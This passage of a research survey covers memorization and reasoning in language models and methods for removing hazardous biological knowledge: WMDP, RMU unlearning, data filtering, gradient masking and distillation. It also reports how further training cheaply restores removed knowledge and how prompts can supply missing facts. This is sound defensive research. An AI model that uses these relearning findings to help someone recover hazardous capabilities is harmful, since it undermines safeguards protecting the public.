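The quantity *τ*₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that the learner has seen once. In the medical example it is about 0.42/*n*. Feldman calculates 0.47/*n* for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of those examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that guesses among ten equally common classes for new examples from these subpopulations gets nine-tenths of them wrong, so its overall error is about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error of around 15%.

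This argument applies only to rare cases whose labels the learner can't work out from other examples, so it doesn't cover reasoning problems whose answers follow from a rule, such as sums or logic puzzles. The examples also don't have to be stored in the model's weights, since a model that looks up cases in a database could reach the same accuracy. The argument therefore counts against deleting rare knowledge, but not against moving it elsewhere. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

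In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained image networks to add up three handwritten digits. In one experiment, they also inserted characters from another dataset, with only one example of each character. A network that processed the three images separately before combining them could find the total for new groups containing two of these characters, provided it had memorized the training data. Networks did much worse if strong weight decay had prevented memorization or if they processed the three images together. The only reasoning involved was addition, but memorizing single examples helped the network apply it to combinations it had never seen.

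### Reasoning without knowledge of the subject

Imagine a physician who reasons flawlessly and can consult any textbook, but has forgotten all medicine. A 75-year-old patient has a new headache and jaw pain when chewing. The physician can look up the dose of a drug or the normal range of a blood test. But choosing the right test requires recognizing that these symptoms together suggest inflamed arteries, which can cause sudden blindness. A search for both symptoms might bring up the diagnosis, but a physician who didn't know of the condition would have no reason to ask a patient with a headache about chewing.

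A six-step chemical synthesis with ten possible reactions at each step has a million routes to check. If a chemist can see that only two reactions are plausible at each step, the number falls to 64. A chemist without that knowledge can apply the same rules of inference but has too many routes to finish checking them.

A model can look up facts such as doses, boiling points and dates when it needs them. But it needs some concepts to work out what to look up, such as the idea that a reagent may attack more than one part of a molecule. Karpathy accepts part of this objection. He told Patel that a model needs a basic curriculum of knowledge, since it can't think properly if it has to look everything up, but that it can do without esoteric facts. However, an essential concept can also be esoteric. Chemists often attach a protecting group, a temporary cap that shields part of a molecule during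 a reaction. Few web pages mention protecting groups, so an edit that removes knowledge seldom used in ordinary text might remove the concept along with the boiling points.

### Moving facts out of the main model

Some researchers have built the separation into the model from the beginning. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, put facts into a database. A helper model went through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, marked facts such as Napoleon's date of birth, and inserted a database query before each one. The resulting database has 54.6 million entries, each consisting of a subject, a relation and a value. The main model then trained on the marked text with the values left out of the loss:

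$$L = -\sum_{t \notin V} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *V* is the set of tokens that the database supplies. The model still reads these tokens, so it learns to write queries and use the replies, but it isn't trained to predict the values itself. The table compares a model with 382 million weights with a standard model trained on the same text without queries.

| | Claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports | Short factual statements completed correctly |
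|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Model with database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Same model with the database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

With its database, the small model scored close to Llama 2 7B on biographies, where the larger model reached 34.0% with 18 times as many weights. Zhao and colleagues take the small model's sharp drop without the database as evidence that it had memorized less. The standard model, whose training rewarded memorization, is a better comparison. It scored only 1.2 points higher on biographies than the small model without its database, so a model of this size evidently stores few of these facts anyway. The 13.5-point difference on short statements is stronger evidence, though the small model still completed 38.5% of them without its database, from facts it had stored or by guessing from the context.

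Forgetting a fact in this system means deleting an entry. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a larger model and a set of invented authors. After they deleted the entries for 5% of the data, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about those authors from those of a model never trained on them. The first model's other scores did not fall. The 382-million-weight model and others like it matched standard models on five tests of language understanding, but the researchers describe those tests as a sanity check and leave complex reasoning as an open problem.

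At Apple, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, stored much of a model's knowledge in a separate bank of weights. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by content, then repeatedly divided each group into 16 smaller ones, giving four levels of groups. In their main models, every group in the top three levels has its own block of MLP neurons. For each document or question, a retrieval program finds the matching groups and adds their blocks to a small "anchor" model that is always in use. The anchor trains on all the text, while a block trains only on documents from its group, which protects it from being overwritten by training on other documents.

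An ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights gave the correct atomic numbers for 17% of the elements that were rarest in the training data. With further training and memory blocks about a tenth of its size, it gave the correct numbers for 83%. To check that such gains didn't come only from the extra weights and training, the researchers also trained a general-purpose block of the same size for each model. The table gives average scores in percent with each kind of block.

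| Anchor model | Specific knowledge, general block | Specific knowledge, matching blocks | Common knowledge, general block | Common knowledge, matching blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 35.7 | 40.3 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| 410M | 41.8 | 45.9 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| 1.4B | 51.3 | 54.9 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

The matching blocks added 3.6 to 4.6 points on tests of specific knowledge, such as trivia and science questions, but less than one point on tests of common knowledge. We would expect this if the blocks held rare facts and the anchor held everything else. But the common-knowledge tests, which cover reading comprehension, predicting a missing word and working out what a pronoun refers to, include no mathematics or formal logic. Pouransari and colleagues leave improving the anchor's reasoning to future work.

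The anchor may have benefited from having less to memorize. With its general-purpose block, the 410-million-weight model scored 55.5% on common knowledge, compared with 53.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. But the block increases the number of weights by about 12%, which could explain some of the difference.

### Whether less memory makes a better reasoner

A preprint by Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), *Digital Metabolism*, appears to support Karpathy's suspicion that models would reason better with less in memory. In a very small experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, to forget which countries 15 cities are in. The training penalized the right answer when the prompt didn't contain it and rewarded it when the prompt did. It also changed the model's internal state at layer 20 to keep a simple classifier from reading the answer there.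 Afterwards, the model recalled none of the 15 facts unaided, and the classifier did no better than chance. A control model, trained only to use information in the prompt, still recalled 95%, so the forgetting evidently came from the added penalties.

The claim about reasoning has no comparable support. Peng and colleagues give no accuracy on GSM8K, only the model's answers to two of its problems. The model now divides its answers into numbered steps, but as printed they break off before the final result. The researchers compare them with the answers of the original model, which had solved both problems, but not with the control's. They concede that the numbered steps could be a side effect of another part of the training, which was meant to keep the model's predictions close to the original's.

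They suggest that forgetting the facts freed capacity for logic, but 15 facts take up almost none of the model's capacity. Storing each fact means picking one of about 200 countries, which takes less than 8 bits. At 2 bits per weight, all 15 would fill about 60 of the model's 500 million weights.

A much larger experiment improved reasoning by giving a model more convenient access to memory. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, added a lookup table for short phrases, called Engram. At each position, a fixed formula converts the last two and last three tokens into addresses in the table, and the model retrieves the lists of numbers stored there. Different phrases can share an address, and one phrase can have several meanings, so the model checks the retrieved entry against the context. In simplified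 form,

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state, a list of *d* numbers, and *k* and *v* are two transformed versions of the retrieved entry. The function *σ* turns the match between *h* and *k* into a number *α* between 0 and 1. If the entry doesn't fit, *α* is close to 0 and the entry has little effect.

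Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion were active per token. Both were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 routed experts in each layer, while the other had 55 and put the freed weights into the lookup table.

| Test | 72 experts | 55 experts and lookup table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
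| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| BigBench-Hard | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |

The lookup table helped with reasoning and mathematics at least as much as with trivia. The researchers think this is because an ordinary model uses several layers to identify what a phrase refers to. In an example they take from earlier work, the model's internal state at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents a country for three layers, then a royal title, and only at layer 6 the person. A lookup can supply the phrase as a unit, which leaves more layers for other work. Consistent with this explanation, layer 5 of the model with the table was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without it.

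Adding memory helps only up to a limit. In smaller models of fixed total size, the loss was lowest when the table took up 20% to 25% of the weights that were inactive for any given token.

These results support Karpathy's view that recall and reasoning compete, but they suggest that the two compete for layers of computation as well as storage space. That would also explain why a lookup table can help where extra experts did little in the path-finding experiments of Jelassi and colleagues. Unlike extra experts, a lookup frees some of the computation the model already does for each token. On this evidence, a developer could improve reasoning by reducing the computation needed for recall, without reducing what the model knows.

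Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in the finished model, which then kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. The table may instead mostly help the model recognize names, so that without it the model can't reach facts stored elsewhere, as when researchers suppressed the neuron for Barack Obama. Some of the damage may also come from co-adaptation, since the rest of the model had never worked without the table. The researchers expected this mismatch to make results on more complex tasks unreliable, so they concentrated on facts and reading comprehension and did not report reasoning scores, which would have been the most direct test of a cognitive core. To make the test fair, researchers could switch the table off at random during training, so that the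 rest of the model learned to work without it, and then measure mathematics and logic with the table on and off.

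## Removing hazardous knowledge while keeping general ability

A developer may want a model that can teach virology and help plan an experiment but knows too little about biological weapons to help anyone make one. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge by how hazardous it is. General science, such as what mitochondria do, should stay in the model, and directly dangerous instructions should not be there at all. The middle layer is expert knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material, a component of it or closely related to it. The paper proposes removing this layer, on the theory that doing so will also remove much of the worst material.

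Removing hazardous knowledge is a broader task than stopping recitation, which only requires preventing one exact wording. Papers, textbooks and exam questions state the same scientific fact in different words, and a model can rephrase it. An edit that stops a model from giving the fact in response to one kind of question could leave it available through another. Documents that contain hazardous knowledge also often contain harmless knowledge that a vaccine researcher needs.

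The K-FAC edit doesn't suit this task because it selects weight directions by curvature rather than content. It would treat an obscure fact about a pathogen like any other obscure fact, and it could miss hazardous facts that many web pages repeat. Researchers have therefore turned to methods that select by content. These methods change the trained model, leave hazardous text out of the training data, or steer hazardous knowledge into weights that the developer can delete.

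### Unlearning after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove some knowledge or ability. To measure it, Li and colleagues had experts write WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that falls between general background and directly hazardous information. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may not be able to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

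Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions (WMDP-Bio). A score in the thirties or low forties is therefore weak evidence that a model knows anything about the subject.

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, which they first called CUT and which researchers now call RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It needs one collection of hazardous text and one of general text. Further training then minimizes

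$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\,\lVert h_\theta - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\text{original}} \rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the model's internal state at a chosen layer, *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far to push the state along it, and *α* sets the weight on preserving general ability. The first term moves the state for hazardous text to an arbitrary place, which leaves the later layers without useful input. The second term keeps the state for general text close to its original value.

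Li and colleagues reported that neither adversarial prompts nor simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states could recover the knowledge. They intended unlearning for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it before offering a model to the public. Outsiders who have the weights can train the model further.

Even harmless further training can undo RMU. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to three recent open models that had scored between 78.9% and 83.4% on WMDP-Bio. This lowered their WMDP-Bio scores to between 29.2% and 44.1%, and their scores on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, by at most 4.3 percentage points. They then trained the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, leaving out the life-science material, and the WMDP-Bio scores rose to between 60.8% and 82.0%.

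### Leaving the data out

A more thorough approach is to remove the hazardous text before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subjects that WMDP-Bio covers. Their strong filter discarded any document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of the training data. In the last 50 billion tokens, a weaker version used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents that the strong filter would have discarded. Filtering, including the classifier, took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

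The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests outside biology. To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test that scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing.

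The lack of visible damage is encouraging, but a filter this broad removes a lot of useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flags is relevant. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that using no filter can be best for language models when training data is scarce. That paper studies filtering for quality rather than hazard, but its finding is a reason to expect that discarding harmless documents does some harm to the model.

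Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own training data, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained one model on the filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. The researchers call this a 33% reduction, because accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The drop is well outside the margin of error, but the unfiltered model had so little of this knowledge that the experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a stronger model.

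The study also shows that it is hard to judge a filter in advance. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on artificial test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. But when the researchers added it as a second check on the filter they eventually chose, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the artificial documents were too unlike real training data.

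Hazardous sentences often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. As a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject, they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version of the method, the model still read these tokens but did not train to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. They measured the effect as a slowdown in training:

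$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}$$

The slowdown from filtering is $C/C_0(\ell)$, where $C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, $\ell$ is that model's loss on medical text, and $C_0(\ell)$ is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. In models with 1.8 billion weights, removing whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30, and replacing tokens with placeholders produced one of more than 7,000. Loss may exaggerate the benefit of methods that change which tokens a model trains to predict, so the researchers also tested the models on two medical exams. All the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

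Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, to test whether a model that knows nothing about a subject can still recognize dangerous questions about it. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They suggest that refusal here only requires telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

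### Steering the knowledge into removable weights

Filtering requires finding nearly all of the hazardous text. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which limits which weights each kind of training text can change, so that developers can later delete the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge. Memorization sinks apply a similar idea to individual passages. Shilov and colleagues developed a variant of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. In each block of the model, they set aside a few MLP neurons and one attention head as removable weights, then treated the training text according to its label.

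| Training text | Removable weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | Used and updated | Used but not updated |
| Labelled as harmless | Switched off | Used and updated |
| Unlabelled | Used and updated | Used and updated |

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. The model can work without them because it was trained to do so on the text labelled harmless.

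The method still works when some of the text to be forgotten is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the removable weights have learned some Spanish from the labelled text, training on unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those weights too.

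They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the model retained less biology than models trained on filtered articles. However, it learned more slowly, and an ordinary model would have reached the same general performance with 5% or 6% less computation. The filtered models did slightly better on general subjects than an unfiltered model, because the computation saved by leaving out biology went to training on other articles.

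Some users, such as vaccine researchers, may need the hazardous knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch the modules on or off for different users. At 800 million weights, the model nearly matched five separately trained models, each with different data filtered out, and used about a fifth of their total training compute.

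The modules had a clear advantage when half of the training text had no labels. Roland and colleagues measured the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss on a removed subject, so 1 means nothing was removed. The average was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with data filtering, which had to treat unlabelled text as harmless. Even 0.60 leaves a lot of ability. One reason may be that the ordinary model saw only about 40 million tokens on each subject, so most of its ability with such text came from general training.

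These methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead move knowledge within an already trained mixture-of-experts model, with a method called REX. They add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that the model uses most for hazardous text relative to general text. They then train the model further, updating only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on general text. Finally, they remove the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to what remains. The table compares REX with RMU alone. The last column gives WMDP-Bio scores after training on the 250 million tokens of general instructions.

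| Model | Method | MMLU, original → after removal | WMDP-Bio, original → after removal | WMDP-Bio after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | RMU | 82.4 → 82.4 | 83.2 → 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | REX | 82.4 → 77.2 | 83.2 → 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | RMU | 85.0 → 84.3 | 83.4 → 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Intern-S2 | REX | 85.0 → 81.0 | 83.4 → 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | RMU | 74.3 → 70.0 | 78.9 → 29.2 | 60.8 |
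| Gemma 4 | REX | 74.3 → 68.7 | 78.9 → 33.6 | 41.3 |

REX reduces general ability more than its summary suggests. Jin and colleagues write that removing the new experts changes Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than 3 points, but the score had already fallen before that step, and the total loss is 5.2 points. Biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU but account for 57% to 75% of the decrease across the three models, so most of the loss is in subjects close to the knowledge REX is meant to remove.

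The results in the last column aren't directly comparable because the two methods were tested differently. For RMU, the researchers trained the model after unlearning. For REX, they put the new experts back, trained the whole model and then took the experts out again, which could also remove anything the model had relearned about biology. A developer could do the same before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well REX would resist further training by outsiders.

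### Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

The usual test of whether removal has worked is to train the model further and see whether the knowledge returns, which is called relearning. But fast relearning does not prove that the model kept the knowledge, because a capable model can also learn a new subject quickly. Interpreting the result therefore depends on the training text and the comparison model.

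Training on unrelated text gives the clearest evidence that RMU left most of the knowledge in the weights. General instructions that excluded the life sciences could hardly have taught Qwen3.5 the answers to hundreds of specialist biology questions, and the same training raised the original model's score by less than a point. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained their models on general Wikipedia text. Models treated with circuit breaking, another method that disrupts the internal states produced by hazardous text, soon recovered their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models gained none.

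When the further training uses text on the removed subject, the model should be compared with one that never learned that subject. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text each version of their Wikipedia model needed to match an ordinary model's loss on biology.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
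| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The model with gradient masking therefore needed about two-thirds of that amount of biology text, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth. This is strong evidence that gradient masking removed most of the knowledge and that RMU mostly hid it.

The advantage of filtering over unlearning varies between studies. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to WMDP-Bio, more than ten times as much as models treated with the unlearning methods they tested. Rathi and Radford's largest models needed 13 times as many tokens to match an unfiltered model on medical text after token removal as after the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. A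 document filter that misses many medical passages lets the model learn from them, so it needs less retraining to catch up.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed most directly that you can't tell from a model's answers whether knowledge is gone. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, including on Korean text. When they trained both on Korean afterward, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

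This suggests a way to make unlearning last. In distillation, a new model trains to reproduce another model's outputs. If the original has gone through unlearning, the new model copies its behaviour but not the knowledge hidden in its weights. Distillation from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The repair starts from the weights

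$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, *β* sets its strength, and *α* sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger *α* made relearning slower but the repair took more computation. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining took. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

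Those results come from small models that had to forget a language or some types of arithmetic. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B and tested it on WMDP, relearning slowed, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A commenter on *distillation robustifies unlearning*, the Alignment Forum post about the work, objects that distilling an unlearned model is much like filtering data with that model as the classifier. The follow-up post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that removal requires either never teaching the model the knowledge or damaging the model enough to destroy it, and that even heavy damage doesn't guarantee success.

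### The price of relearning

Even the most durable methods add only a modest amount of computation to relearning. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the effect of O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 in computer time. In their own experiments, they left viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Restoring the lost performance of their largest model, which has 3 billion weights, cost about $80.

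These estimates assume that someone already has suitable data and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that data could be the larger obstacle. Experts assembled the WMDP questions and texts at a cost of more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain. But O'Brien and colleagues also say that no one knows how much of this material an attacker would need. If a small collection were enough, data would be a much smaller obstacle.

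If a company keeps its model's weights private, it matters less how much training it would take to restore the removed knowledge, because the company controls further training. Filtering or unlearning can then protect against users who get past the model's refusals, since a model without the knowledge has less to reveal. Information that users supply themselves remains a problem.

### Hazardous facts in the prompt

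A model that lacks a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. None of their defences worked when they trained the model further and also supplied the abstract.

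This result follows from the goal, because a model that keeps its general reading and reasoning abilities can apply them to a hazardous document. Storing facts in a database outside the model would not remove the problem, though the developer could limit access to the database.

The test was easier than real use because each abstract contained the answer. A real user would first have to find the right document, which takes some knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a user can find the information with a search engine, the model may offer little extra help.

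Some evidence suggests that advanced models offer more than search does. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4 (2025) performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search in trials graded by biosecurity experts. But that model had both specialist knowledge and the ability to reason, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. A more informative trial would give one group an ordinary model and another a model with the specialist knowledge filtered out, and let both models search the web.

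### Facts a model could work out

Removing a fact achieves little if the model can infer it from general science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. It notes that language models have been surprisingly able to infer general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data. A filter that checks one document at a time could let all of the pieces through.

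Maiwald and colleagues' protein models give a rough measure of how far related data can replace missing data. They filtered viral proteins out of some models' training data and tested how well all the models ranked the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation with laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore got about 36% of the unfiltered models' gain from scale, though the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval: 13% to 60%). On other proteins, both kinds of model improved equally.

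Missing data can be a real barrier, because in the same figures the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found this pattern for medicine in language models of up to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues found it for hazardous subjects in models of up to 5 billion. The gap can widen even while filtered models improve. The filtered protein models got better at viral proteins as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

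Whether a model can infer a fact also depends on the fact. Some facts follow from well-known principles, while others, such as which of several plausible laboratory methods fails in practice, require an experiment. The near-chance scores of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models suggest that the models did not infer the missing answers from general science. But those models had only 6.9 billion weights and no training to follow instructions, and the tests did not ask them to reason step by step. A model that can reason over thousands of tokens might reach answers that they could not.

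Researchers could test this by filtering the training data of a large reasoning model, then giving it two sets of harmless specialist questions. Experts would sort the questions in advance, putting those they judge answerable from general science in the first set and the rest in the second. If the model solved only the first set, filtering would still withhold the details that take experiments to discover. The developer would also have some idea of which hazardous facts a filter can't withhold.

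### What developers say they do

Several major developers say they filter harmful text from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, how, or how well the filtering worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* makes a similar criticism of model cards, which developers publish to describe their models. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether a filter is as thorough as the ones in published experiments.

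Anthropic's filtering study gives more detail than most, but it describes an experiment and doesn't name a released model trained with the filter. A developer can also report "filtering" that has little to do with weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content, sensitive personal information, and duplicates, the last to reduce memorization. It leaves filters for specific harms to future versions.

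Some developers of biological models are more specific. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Removable modules are at an earlier stage. Roland and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, say using them in a commercial model would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. They also don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.
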